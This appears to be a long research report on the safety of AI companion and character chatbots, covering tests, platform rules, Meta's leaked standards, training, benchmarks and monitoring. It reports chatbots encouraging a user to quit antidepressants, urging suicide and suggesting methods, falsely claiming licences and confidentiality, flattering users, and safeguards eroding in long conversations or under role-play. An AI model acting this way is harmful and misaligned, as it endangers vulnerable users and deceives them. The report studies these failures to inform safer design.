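The remark comes from a test by two American consumer groups, the Consumer Federation of America and U.S. PIRG Education Fund. For *No license required*, one researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was dissatisfied with her medication and her psychiatrist. The researcher chose the four most used general therapist characters and the most used psychiatrist, then held one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each, on the default model. By 14 January 2026, the five characters had a combined 18.6 million interactions.

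Two of the five characters eventually gave the user a plan for coming off her medication. When she first suggested stopping it to the most popular therapist, at message 48, the character asked about side effects and whether her doctor knew. About 16 messages later it praised her bravery. At message 68 she asked whether stopping was a good idea, and it again recommended a slow reduction under a doctor's guidance. Around message 97 it supplied its own plan. When she mentioned, near message 115, that her psychiatrist thought the drug was good for her, it answered, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The psychiatrist character resisted until about message 149.

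The therapist was cautious only intermittently, so a tester who stopped at message 68 might have concluded that the safeguards worked. Hengesbach and Winters connect this result with OpenAI's acknowledgement in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A model continues the text it is given, and after a hundred messages most of that text may be a sympathetic discussion of why the medication is bad, so the replies can get slightly worse each time.

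All five characters flattered the user or agreed with her at some point, and one claimed to hold a licence. All five also assured her that the conversation was confidential, although Character.AI's terms allow the company to distribute and commercialise what users submit.

Character.AI's guidelines tell users not to give or receive medical, legal, financial or tax advice, according to ConductAtlas' *Professional Advice Prohibition*. ConductAtlas also notes that the terms say the chatbot has no professional status and users should treat everything it writes as fiction. A line below the text box repeats throughout the chat that the content is fiction. Therapist characters also carry a warning that they are not licensed professionals, but it disappears once the user starts typing. Creators' descriptions of their characters contradict these disclaimers. One of the therapists is described as "a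 licensed therapist", and the psychiatrist offers to "provide a diagnosis".

If the guidelines are read literally, the psychiatrist's creator has broken them by offering diagnoses and the user has broken them by asking how to come off her medication, but oddly, the model that gave her the plan has not. Telling her that the psychiatrist is fictional doesn't help much, since a lower dose has the same effect on her body either way.

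The test can't show how often such advice appears, because one tester held only one conversation with each character. The tester also kept steering towards stopping the medication. But the creators' descriptions were public on some of the most popular therapist pages on the site, so Character.AI could have enforced its rule there without inspecting private chats.

### One rule, three conversations

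Character.AI's rule on self-harm combines these difficulties. In the May 2026 text, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Wellbeing and Self-Harm Content Prohibition*, the company asks users to "be mindful" when discussing self-harm, eating disorders or suicide, and prohibits "promotion, glorification, or encouragement of these topics".

A user might tell her companion that she has been having suicidal thoughts. The rule was clearly written with such conversations in mind, and neither she nor the character's creator has broken it. If the model changes the subject, its reply is poor but still within the rule, because it doesn't encourage anything and the rule doesn't require an offer of help. California's statute does require operators to have a protocol for such disclosures. The greater risk is a filter that reacts to the topic. ConductAtlas records a Character.AI notice that reads, "Your message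 may not meet our community guidelines and wasn't sent." Answering a disclosure with that notice would falsely suggest to a suicidal person that she had done something wrong.

Suppose a user is writing a scene in which a ruined gangster takes his own life. The rule allows the scene to depict suicide but not to glorify it. If the other characters treat the death as a waste, the scene almost certainly doesn't glorify it. A moderator might decide otherwise if they toast the dead man for taking the only honourable way out, even though characters' opinions need not be the author's. *Romeo and Juliet* would be a hard case under this test, and harder still under JanitorAI's ban on presenting suicide as inevitable, since a sense of inevitability is much of what makes a story tragic. Responsibility also depends on who wrote the toast, because the user may have broken the rule if she wrote it or asked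 for it, but not if the model added it unprompted.

In the third conversation, the user from the first one tells her companion that she has a plan to end her life, and the character approves. This is plainly encouragement, but the user has not broken the rule, because she received the encouragement and didn't give it. The creator has broken the rule only if the character definition invites such replies, as some have. Futurism reported in 2024 that Character.AI was hosting dozens of characters that invited users to role-play suicidal thoughts, a year after its terms had banned glorifying suicide. But if the creator wrote a kindly companion without mentioning suicide, the fault lies with the operator that runs the model, which may have broken the law or its own internal standards. In that case, nobody who agreed to the published rule has broken it, although this is by far the most dangerous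 of the three conversations.

JanitorAI's wording handles the third case better. It forbids "any bot, character, or user" to advocate that real people should harm themselves, so the reply itself is a violation and moderators have grounds to remove the character. Removing the character won't help, however, if the approval came from the underlying model, which also generates the other characters' replies. JanitorAI also bans encouragement of suicide in character dialogue, so a strict reading would prohibit a scene in which one fictional gangster urges another to die.

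### Should any subject be off limits?

Hardly anyone defends a chatbot that urges a real person to die, but people disagree about how much else an operator should give up to prevent it.

Nomi became the test case in early 2025. Al Nowatzki, a podcaster who experiments with chatbots, had spent five months talking to a Nomi companion called Erin. In their story, another woman had shot Erin dead, and Erin was speaking to him from the afterlife. He wrote that he wanted to be where she was, and the character approved. When he made clear that this meant killing himself, it suggested methods. Nowatzki, who was never at risk, wondered whether the absurd plot had caused these responses, so he repeated the experiment with a new companion on default settings. According to Guo, it recommended methods within six prompts, and the next day it sent him two unprompted messages encouraging him to kill himself.

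Nowatzki had asked Nomi's developer, Glimpse AI, for a hard stop whenever suicide came up, or at least a helpline number. A support worker replied that "we don't want to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". The company later gave Guo a more serious argument, that simple word blocks and blind refusals have "severe consequences of their own". This concern is reasonable, because somebody who finally confides in a companion may feel rejected if it refuses to talk when they most need support. Leibo and colleagues also treat excessive refusal as a failure just as serious as inappropriate speech.

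However, the company defended its companions' freedom to discuss suicide, when the complaint was that they had encouraged it. A model can talk about suicide at length without recommending it. Jain told Guo something similar, that what Nomi calls censorship is really just guardrails. Glimpse AI also mentioned "malicious users" who get around the companion's good instincts, but it should take more than six prompts to defeat an ordinary companion on default settings. The comparison with friendship doesn't help the company either, since a good friend would listen but also object. Leibo and colleagues also want companions to push back gently at times, though their concern is hurtful or extremist talk, which users may take to be acceptable if a companion lets it pass.

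Other users had described experiences like Nowatzki's on Nomi's Discord server since 2023. After an anonymous tip, the researcher Raffaele Ciriello tested the service's free tier and reported in *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (2025) that it gave him detailed instructions for serious violence. eSafety learned that Nomi has since instructed its companions to reject encouragement of self-harm, which suggests that the company no longer considers every such limit to be censorship.

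Writers and role-players have a stronger case for being left alone. Their stories often resemble novels that any adult can buy, including romances in which a woman falls in love with her captor. Kieserman and colleagues found far more complaints on Reddit about too little sexual content than about too much. Users described filters that cut off a scene at its climax or blocked a kiss, while characters could still make degrading remarks about gender or disability. Many also believed heavier filtering had made the characters passive and dull. Kieserman and colleagues warn that these users may move to services with fewer rules if operators restrict the model too much.

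The best reply is that a novel is finished before anyone reads it. Readers of fan fiction can check the tags and avoid what upsets them, but a tag on a chatbot character describes only the opening situation, and the model makes up the rest. One Reddit user posted a screenshot of a coercive sexual scene to warn others who find such material triggering. This is a good reason to let users set limits that hold throughout a story, but a weaker reason to ban dark stories altogether. Nowatzki's second companion had no dark plot and still encouraged him to kill himself, so a ban on dark stories would not have stopped it.

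Child-safety groups want to keep minors off these services entirely. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, concluded that Character.AI posed "unacceptable risks" and that nobody under 18 should use it. It argued that teenagers test boundaries and act on impulse, and that a companion that goes along with them makes this more dangerous. In its tests, it repeatedly obtained advice that could have led directly to harm. An adult's right to read disturbing fiction does not address these risks to minors. Character.AI largely conceded that minors should be kept away when it closed open-ended chat to under-18s, citing questions from regulators. It first limited them to two hours a day, Fortune (2025) reported.

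Age limits have drawbacks too. They cut off teenagers who were using the service harmlessly, and they work only if the operator knows how old its users are. They also do nothing to protect vulnerable adults.

Clinicians are more worried about those adults. An article in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that chatbots should be "contraindicated for suicidal patients", because their strong tendency to validate whatever a user says can turn a passing impulse into an act. It describes a psychiatrist who posed as a desperate 14-year-old with ten popular chatbots and found that several urged him to kill himself. On this view, the danger comes from the chatbots' tendency to agree, which banning subjects cannot remove. The antidepressant conversations support this, since the characters did most harm when they were supportive.

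But a doctor can decline to prescribe a drug to a particular patient, whereas an operator seldom knows that a user is suicidal until she says so in a conversation. She may also have nowhere else to go. Hengesbach and Winters, who are not enthusiastic about such chatbots, cite an estimate of 1,600 Americans with anxiety or depression for every available provider, and a study in which people who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot reported fewer symptoms. Its makers had trained it on good clinical practice, which is very different from asking a general model to play a therapist and telling users to treat its replies as fiction.

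## Safeguards built into the model

The people who train a chatbot or write its instructions must decide thousands of individual cases, and they can decide very few of them from a word like "objectionable". For the rest, they need internal content standards, which the public rarely sees.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The best-known exception is "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that covered Meta AI and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters described it in August 2025, in a report that Global News also published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The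 standards were only a minimum, since an acceptable reply wasn't necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

Many of the rules were specific. If a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift completely naked, the model had to refuse. If the user asked for her topless with her hands over her breasts, it could instead produce a picture of her holding an enormous fish. For a request for "kids fighting", it could show a boy punching a girl, but not a realistic image of one girl impaling another. It could show someone kicking an elderly man, but not death or gore.

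Under the rules for text, Meta AI could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice using phrases such as "I recommend", but it could write a false story about a public figure if it labelled the story as untrue. The standards banned hate speech but allowed statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic, which covers much of what most people mean by hate speech. For example, Meta AI could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

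The passage that caused the scandal let Meta's chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could comment on a child's attractiveness but not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited content that sexualises children.

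Even if Meta had such a policy, as it may well have, a contractor who followed the standards would have approved a romantic reply to a child, and training on that approval would have made similar replies more likely. Reuters saw the standards but not the training records, so its report can't show how often this happened. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of the material, because producing it is different from letting a user post it.

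Business Insider later obtained the revised guidelines. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, they bar romantic role-play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, and anything that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. The chatbots may still discuss abuse, so an abused child can presumably still confide in one. The Decoder (2025) reported that another Meta spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted the earlier guidelines were inadequate and called the new measures "interim changes".

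Meta did not give Reuters the updated document. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the leaked rules grim but found their secrecy frustrating, because documents like this are some of the best descriptions of what to expect from a chatbot. The Reuters report includes no comparable document from Replika, Character.AI or Chai, so Meta's standards show how detailed such rules can be, but not what the companion companies decided.

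### What the model learns from

Before any fine-tuning, a language model learns from a large collection of text. An operator can run a classifier over that text and the fine-tuning examples, and delete whatever it doesn't want the model to imitate. Chai told eSafety that it checked the initial training data of all its own models for child sexual exploitation and abuse, self-harm and pornography. Character.AI reported similar checks on the fine-tuning data for every model on its service.

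Deleting harmful examples from the training data doesn't always stop a model from producing similar material. eSafety points out that a model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to generate CSEA even if it never saw any, presumably by combining the two. A very thorough clean-up of text could also remove examples that the operator needs, such as conversations about suicide, without which the model has no chance to learn how a good friend would respond.

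An operator can also clean only the data it controls, and outside suppliers had trained many of the models these services used. The table shows the mix of models each company reported for September 2025. A community model is one that volunteers have fine-tuned and shared on a site such as Hugging Face.

| Operator | Its own models | Commercial models, as released | Commercial models, already fine-tuned | Community models |
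|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai | 44% | 22% | 33% | 0% |
| Character.AI | 33% | 0% | 52% | 15% |
| Chub AI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nomi | 17% | 67% | 0% | 17% |

These percentages count models, not conversations, so one model among many may write most of the replies. They also include models that never write to users, such as those that turn text into speech or check other models' output. eSafety's other published figures suggest that Chai had built all of its models that produced text, images or video, and used outside models for other tasks.

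A companion service may not have built its own model from scratch. Nomi said it did no initial training on its proprietary models, so it must have started from a model that another organisation had trained. Nomi could filter the examples it added, but not the text used in that initial training.

Chub AI had the weakest safeguards. It had further fine-tuned 56% of its community models, but it reported checking the fine-tuning data for new CSEA on only 11% of them and for self-harm or pornography on none. Its main safeguard was to choose models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content. This is a reasonable start for a small company that can't train its own model, provided it tests the candidates before choosing. Chub AI told the regulator that it tested some of its models but changed nothing as a result during the period, and it had no way to verify that its choices worked.

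### Rating the replies

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach a model which of two plausible replies is better, since removing bad examples doesn't teach this. The model writes two or more replies to the same message, and a person following the internal standards marks the best one or grades each one. Developers use many thousands of these judgements to train a second program, the reward model, which predicts the grade a person would give. They then adjust the original model so that it writes more of what the reward model scores highly.

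Internal documents start to influence the chatbot through the ratings, which require people to read conversations. Smith (2025) describes Business Insider's interviews with four contract workers who reviewed real exchanges with Meta's chatbots to help improve them. The workers found users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. An operator that trains on real chats still has to let people or software inspect them, even though built-in safeguards are sometimes presented as the private alternative to monitoring.

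Nomi told eSafety that it used a classifier to detect CSEA and self-harm during this stage. It also argued that a well-trained model learns to recognise distress during general training and can respond with more intuition and empathy. That could be true of a good model, but Al Nowatzki's experience in early 2025 showed that Nomi's training had not reliably taught its companions to respond safely.

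After training, a chatbot can also draft several replies and show the user only the one that a reward model scores highest. Chai may work this way, since eSafety lists Chai's reward model among the tools that companies apply to finished replies. Chai said it used the reward model against CSEA, self-harm and pornography on every model it hosted itself. Its "Family Friendly Score", which penalises replies in training, also measures how much pornography users receive from a model.

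### Weighing engagement against harm

A companion company wants replies that keep people talking, so a reward model that considered only safety would be bad for business. One simple way to combine the two aims is

score = engagement − λ × harm

where engagement is a prediction of how much the user will like the reply, harm is a prediction of how dangerous it is, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily harm counts. The formula is a simplification, and none of the companies has said that it uses exactly this one.

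Suppose a user writes that she is thinking of stopping her antidepressants. Reply A praises her courage, and reply B asks whether her doctor knows. In this invented example, A scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.4 for harm, while B scores 0.7 and 0.05. Each reply's total is its engagement score minus λ times its harm score, and the user sees the reply with the higher total. If λ is 0.2, A gets 0.9 − 0.08 = 0.82 and B gets 0.7 − 0.01 = 0.69, so she sees A. If λ is 1, A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.65, so she sees B. The replies tie when 0.9 − 0.4λ = 0.7 − 0.05λ, which gives λ = 0.2 / 0.35, or about 0.57.

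The same model, with the same examples and the same list of banned subjects, can therefore encourage a user or slow her down depending on the size of the penalty for harmful replies. The company sets that size directly, or indirectly through the number of cautious examples it includes in the training set, and the terms of service don't mention it. A company that says it penalises harmful replies reveals little about its service unless it also says how large the penalty is. eSafety reports that Chai applies a penalty but doesn't give its size.

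Setting λ very high creates a different problem. Suppose reply C refuses to discuss medication at all and scores 0.2 for engagement and 0 for harm. C outscores B once λ passes 10. The chatbot then doesn't encourage the user to stop her tablets, but it doesn't ask about her doctor either.

A large penalty also doesn't reduce harm that the scoring program fails to detect. "That takes incredible courage" is a pleasant sentence, and a program that scored it without the preceding hundred messages might give it a harm score of 0.05, the same as B's. A would then score 0.2 higher than B at every value of λ. This is a serious weakness for companion services because the antidepressant test found some of the worst advice in long, supportive conversations. A better harm score would help, but it would probably have to account for much more of the conversation.

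### Hidden instructions and separate models

Retraining takes time and money, so operators often change the system prompt instead. Nomi told eSafety that it did this after red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Nomi puts a hidden instruction against child sexual exploitation and abuse and the encouragement of self-harm in each companion's "Boundaries" section, one of the fields where users describe how they want their companion to behave. The instruction is always present, even if the user leaves the field blank.

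An instruction of this kind can apply to every companion immediately, including those created years ago. But the model may follow it in most chats and ignore it when the story strongly favors a conflicting response. The regulator did not test the instruction, so its effect is unknown. Nomi also said that it held back models that failed its red-team checks for self-harm, which should be a stronger safeguard if the checks are demanding.

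A service can also use different models for different situations, as Chai does when its classifiers flag a message about self-harm or CSEA. This eases the trade-off between engagement and harm, because the usual model can stay lively while a much more cautious one handles emergencies. However, the switch depends on the flag, so the usual model still replies if the classifier mistakes a real cry for help for fictional dialogue.

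It's also unclear how much of Chai's system was running between July and September 2025, the period the company was asked about. eSafety found that Chai did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm during those months, and lists redirecting messages about self-harm among the improvements that companies made or planned afterwards.

Before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s, it gave them a separate model with what it called "extensive model alignment", meaning further training towards the behaviour it wanted. Minors also had a narrower set of characters and stricter filters on their conversations. The company told eSafety that it had trained all but one of its other proprietary models on the same initial data as the under-18 model. Most of the difference between the under-18 and adult versions must therefore have come from the later training, the filters and the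 choice of characters.

A separate model for minors makes sense, because a scene that suits an adult reader of dark fiction may be wrong for a 13-year-old. But the age checks were so weak that a teenager who claimed to be an adult would have received the adult model, and the teenagers most eager for adult content had the most reason to lie about their age.

### A test of sixteen platforms

The companies list their safeguards but do not show how well they work. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* tested 16 of the most visited character platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Chub AI. It left out services like Replika that centre on one private companion. Wei, Zhang and Tyson presented the paper in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference.

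The researchers selected 100 popular characters on each platform and 100 others from the site's default listing. Their 5,000 questions came from SALAD-Bench, a public collection designed to draw out unsafe answers in 16 categories, such as toxic language, fraud and dangerous information. They divided the full set among the characters in each group of 100, so every character answered 50 questions, and the study produced 160,000 answers. They opened a new chat for each question. They asked it twice in a row, because some characters begin with a fixed response and some sites cut long answers short.

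A language model called MD-Judge then rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted answers rated 3 or higher as unsafe. They put the same questions to ten general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. The character platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for the general models. Rates for the character platforms ranged from just under 39% for LoveScape to about 80% for Joyland, while every general model stayed below 25%.

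Chub AI had the fifth-highest rate, which suggests that its method of choosing suitable models doesn't work very well. Character.AI had the third-lowest, though its rate was still well above those of all the general models.

The gap was especially wide in some subjects that have little to do with romance or adventure. On questions designed to elicit unfair treatment of social groups or the spread of false beliefs, the general models almost never gave unsafe answers, while the median platform did so about 60% of the time. Role-play can explain why a gangster character talks about crime, but not why a character endorses a medical myth.

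Wei and colleagues also looked at sexual content. Some platforms permit it, so the researchers did not count it against characters allowed to produce it. Characters that were supposed to avoid it failed on 46% of the adult-content questions. This is probably the most useful figure for judging enforcement, because it measures characters against a restriction the platforms set themselves. The other categories use the benchmark's definition of safety, which a platform may never have adopted.

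These figures do not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because the researchers deliberately used the harder questions in the collection. Few people start a chat with a character such as a mafia boss by asking how to commit fraud. The test also used isolated questions, so it could not detect the kind of gradual change that appeared in the antidepressant conversations. A platform could perform better or worse in a long relationship than on this benchmark.

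The automated judge, MD-Judge, is a smaller concern. It matched the researchers' own labels on 85% of 500 answers. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled about 4% more answers unsafe than they did, far too small an error to explain a gap between 18% and 65%. A harder problem is that the benchmark treats fiction as advice. A villain's boast about a robbery may count as unsafe even if nobody could learn anything from it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't want platforms to eliminate every unsafe conversation, since a world of inoffensive characters would be dull.

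The comparison is also becoming out of date, because newer models have replaced the general ones in the test and the platforms can change their own models at any time. The result is strong evidence that character platforms were much less cautious than general assistants in 2025, but it doesn't show how large the difference is at the end of 2026.

### Why playing a character may weaken refusals

Much of the gap probably comes from fine-tuning for role-play, which is also what makes these services attractive. This training rewards the model for staying in character, and a polite refusal breaks character. If the training examples contain many cruel or reckless characters who answer whatever they are asked, the model may learn to do the same in general, not only when playing villains. Because fine-tuning changes the whole model, it can then give a harmful answer even when a user asks a gentle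 character something dangerous.

Wei and colleagues cite earlier laboratory work that supports this explanation. It found that fine-tuning a model for one purpose can make it behave worse in unrelated areas, and that role-play can make models refuse sensitive requests less often. Asking a model to play a part is also a well-known way of getting round its safeguards, and the operator of a companion service has already asked the model to play one.

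Some of the researchers' own results also suggest that tuning a model for sexual content makes it less safe in other ways. Characters allowed to produce sexual content were less safe overall than other characters on all nine platforms that had both kinds, and the difference was statistically significant on five. The researchers had excluded the sexual answers, so the extra failures came from other subjects. These results don't prove that the tuning caused the failures, because creators who write sexual characters may also write more violent or manipulative ones, and the model may be playing them as written.

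The character definition clearly makes a difference. Within every platform, the scores of individual characters varied more than chance would explain. Villains and members of criminal groups had unsafe rates more than 15 percentage points above their platform's average. Humble, optimistic or diplomatic characters were about 10 points below it. A classifier that used such traits, together with popularity and the adult-content label, could pick out the least safe characters with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect. (It had an easier job than a real moderator would, because the researchers left out borderline cases.)

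Refusals were also rare among the platforms' safe answers, with JanitorAI, at 28%, the main exception. But the researchers counted only blocks by the platform and answers containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", so they would have missed refusals made in character, such as a gangster telling the user to get out of his office. A safe answer also need not be a refusal. Among the general models, two versions of Meta's Llama were far safer than the average platform, yet refusals made up less than a tenth of their safe answers. This weakens the argument, which Nomi's developer once made, that the alternative to an unrestricted companion is one that blindly refuses to talk.

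Popular characters gave unsafe answers more often than other characters on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on eight, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and Chub AI, and reached about 10 percentage points on some platforms. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safeguards might make popular characters less appealing. A company that fears losing users would then have a reason to avoid strict safeguards, which in the earlier formula means keeping λ low.

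That may be right, but the study didn't measure how adding safeguards affects a character's popularity. Users may simply prefer darker stories, as the descriptions of Character.AI's most popular characters suggest. Either way, an operator that focuses on its most popular characters would be working where the risk is higher and where most of the conversation takes place.

### How chatbots respond to distress

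A chatbot can obey every ban and still respond badly to someone in trouble. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond to vulnerable users, drawing on about 47,000 turns of conversation with Character.AI, Replika and GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model. Users of the two companion services donated their transcripts. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a study in which 110 people talked to the model weekly for four weeks, with a minimal system prompt and memory that persisted between sessions.

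The researchers removed role-play unrelated to the user's real life, which left 98 conversations from Character.AI and 47 from Replika. They sorted user messages into five types, including distress with an outside cause (such as a death in the family), distress from within, and requests for help. They sorted the replies into seven types, including advice, follow-up questions, emotional validation, and a single type for pushback, boundary-setting and referrals to outside help. A language model did most of the labelling, and it agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

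They then used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would best explain it. The result is an estimated policy, which gives the probability of each type of reply, a, after each type of message, s:

π(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a)

Here Q is the estimated long-run value of that reply. If a follow-up question has a Q one unit higher than advice, the chatbot is about 2.7 times (a factor of e) as likely to ask a question as to give advice. The values describe the chatbot's behaviour, but readers can't infer from them what its developer rewarded in training. For common types of message, the estimates are very close to simple counts of how often each reply occurred, so the method helps mainly where there are few examples.

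When users expressed distress that came from within, GPT-4.1 mostly gave advice. It did so 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. Replika tended to ask follow-up questions, and did so 22 points more often than Character.AI. Character.AI's replies had no dominant pattern, but they were 11 points more likely than GPT-4.1's to validate the user's feelings. They were also 17 points more likely to miss the distress, for instance by carrying on with small talk, which a filter for forbidden content would not flag.

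GPT-4.1's responses also changed over the four weeks. Chu and colleagues estimate that its follow-up questions fell by about 8 percentage points a week for users with internal distress and by about 6 points for users whose distress had an outside cause. It increasingly set boundaries with users in internal distress or referred them elsewhere, but its direct disagreement with them hardly increased. The types of message users sent stayed much the same, so a change in subject doesn't explain the trend, although users may have begun to confide more deeply.

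The decline is more certain for distress with an outside cause, where a simpler analysis of the raw counts confirmed it. For internal distress, that analysis found a smaller decline that was no longer statistically significant. It is also debatable whether asking fewer questions is harmful. Chu and colleagues think questions help users work through a problem instead of dwelling on it, but a referral may be the better reply if someone is in danger. The study didn't measure how users fared afterwards.

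Comparisons between the three chatbots need similar care. The participants in the GPT-4.1 study had agreed to weekly sessions, whereas the companion users chose which of their own conversations to donate and may have withheld the worst ones. The Character.AI transcripts involved 112 different characters, so the lack of a dominant pattern may reflect a mixture of very different personalities. Each estimate also reflects the combined effect of the model, the system prompt and any filters. An operator could separate these effects by changing one component at a time, but researchers with only the transcripts can't.

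## Monitoring conversations and characters

Training can make a companion less likely to write something dangerous, but the operator needs monitoring to find out when it still does. Monitoring methods range from a list of banned words to a moderator who reads the whole chat. The cheap methods capture little of a message's meaning, while the better ones are slow, expensive or intrusive.

### Keyword lists

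A keyword list, or blocklist, costs almost nothing to run. Staff can add a word in minutes and can always see which word triggered a match. Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI all told eSafety that they ran such lists on users' messages. Chub AI used no other filter for requests for new CSEA.

People can express the same thought in far more ways than a list of phrases can cover. In October 2024, Character.AI announced a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide helpline when they typed certain phrases. Dupré reports in *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots* that the news site Futurism tested the pop-up in 16 conversations with characters that offered mental health support. It appeared three times, in response to just two phrases, although the testers had stated suicidal intent in many other plain sentences. More phrases began to trigger it after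 Dupré sent the company questions, but a few weeks later Dupré reported in *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots* that little had changed.

A longer list of terms would have caught more, but it would also have matched crime stories, song lyrics and jokes about exams. In the third quarter of 2025, Character.AI still used a list of terms to decide when to show adults a helpline. In its under-18 version, a classifier also checked the characters' replies.

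### Image matching

Hash-matching looks for images that investigators have already confirmed as child abuse material. Software reduces each uploaded image to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with a database of hashes of the confirmed images. Character.AI used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that can match an image even after small changes, on all its models that handle images. Chub AI used its own tool and a detector from the internet company Cloudflare on some of its models.

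This method is very reliable for images already in a database but can't find new ones. An operator needs a classifier or a person to recognise a picture that a model has just generated. Text also needs other tools, and most companion conversations are text.

Chai's users can't upload images. Nomi's can, but the company did no matching. It told eSafety that uploads never worked in a way that would let users replicate the likeness of an image. That reasonably answers the worry that somebody will use a photograph of a real child to generate new material, but it doesn't address the possibility that the uploaded image is itself illegal. Small companies may now find it easier to get help with this. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and practical resources for developers on 16 November 2026.

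### Classifiers

A classifier scores a message, sometimes together with a few earlier ones, and the operator chooses the score at which the software acts. Because it has learned from labelled examples, the classifier can recognise a sentence that no one has listed in advance.

It still has trouble with fiction, since a threat in a gangster story can use exactly the same words as a real one. If it scores one message at a time, it would also pass most of the sentences in a conversation like the one about antidepressants.

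Character.AI told eSafety that it ran classifiers on the replies of every relevant model between July and September 2025. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a newly unredacted complaint by Kentucky's attorney general, which quotes conversations from 2025. The complaint alleges that characters encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. If the allegations are true and the dates overlap, harmful replies got past the classifiers. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company had added safeguards by then, and one reporter could easily miss a rare failure.

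### Sentiment or intent

eSafety also asked about sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The regulator sees it as a way to notice when a conversation takes a bad turn. None of the four companies used it, although Character.AI was developing a version. Chai said it avoided the method on purpose, as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". Its own system classified intent, meaning what the user was trying to achieve in the conversation.

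Chai has a good point, because sentiment analysis scores murders, funerals and break-ups as negative, and most stories need events like these. It would probably also have rated the worst replies in the antidepressant test as positive.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. eSafety argues that a suitably trained language model can interpret context and intent and recognise coded language, which is close to what Chai claims to do already. Both methods depend on users typing what they feel. In eSafety's survey, 47% of the children who had used a companion or assistant said one had made them feel something negative. Of those, only 10% told the chatbot every time or most times, and 35% did so sometimes.

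Intent classification can also miss a harmful idea that comes from the model. A user who wants comfort after a bad day has an innocent intent, even if the character responds by suggesting that she stop eating. An operator that checks users' intentions therefore still has to check the character's replies.

### Giving a language model the rules

A classifier learns its rules from training examples, so changing a rule usually means labelling new examples and retraining. An operator can instead write the policy in ordinary language and ask a language model whether a message breaks it. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) discusses this method as "policy-as-prompt". Meta's Llama Guard, for example, takes a list of safety categories and labels a text as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the developer supplies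 and explains each decision.

A language model is attractive for monitoring because staff can adjust it quickly. If the system keeps flagging harmless gangster stories, they can add a sentence about fiction to the policy and test the new version the same day. A language model can also consider a long stretch of conversation, which it would need to do to notice a gradual change.

However, checking long stretches of conversation takes much more computation. If the model rereads a 100-message conversation from the start after every new message, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, about 50 times as many as if it checked each one alone. Checking after every twentieth message reduces the total to 20 + 40 + 60 + 80 + 100 = 300, but a dangerous reply could then go unnoticed for up to 19 more messages.

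Neumann and colleagues doubt that a written policy can control a model reliably. Models don't always follow their instructions, and the text under review can contain instructions that influence the verdict. The model's developer has usually also given it instructions that take priority over the operator's, so a service that permits dark fiction could end up with a moderator model that rejects it. They add that a model can't take responsibility for a decision, so they want models only to assist human moderators, and users to be able to appeal. Their paper is an argument about online communities and includes no experiment, but these problems would affect a companion service just as much.

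A vague policy is still vague when a model applies it, so an operator would get more consistent results by giving the model its detailed internal standards, if it has any. eSafety's published findings don't mention any of the four companies using a model this way, although the method should suit small companies that can't train their own classifiers.

### User reports and human reviewers

When users report a reply or a character, the operator hears from someone who knows the context, which software can't provide. But in a private chat the user is the only reader, and may have asked for the forbidden content or may be too distressed to fill in a form. Reports therefore work better for public characters, which many people can see, and for unwanted behaviour such as Replika's sexual advances, but they work badly when the user welcomes the character's replies.

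A human reviewer reads a flagged message, ideally with the surrounding conversation, and decides whether it breaks the rules. People are better than most software at recognising a joke or a fictional storyline. But they are slow, they disagree with one another, and they may not be able to tell from the text whether a user was serious.

### What four companies told the Australian regulator

eSafety's notices of 16 October 2025 went to four of the companion services most popular with Australian children. They asked which tools each company had run on which models between July and September, and how many safety staff it had at the end of that period. The figures are global unless eSafety states otherwise.

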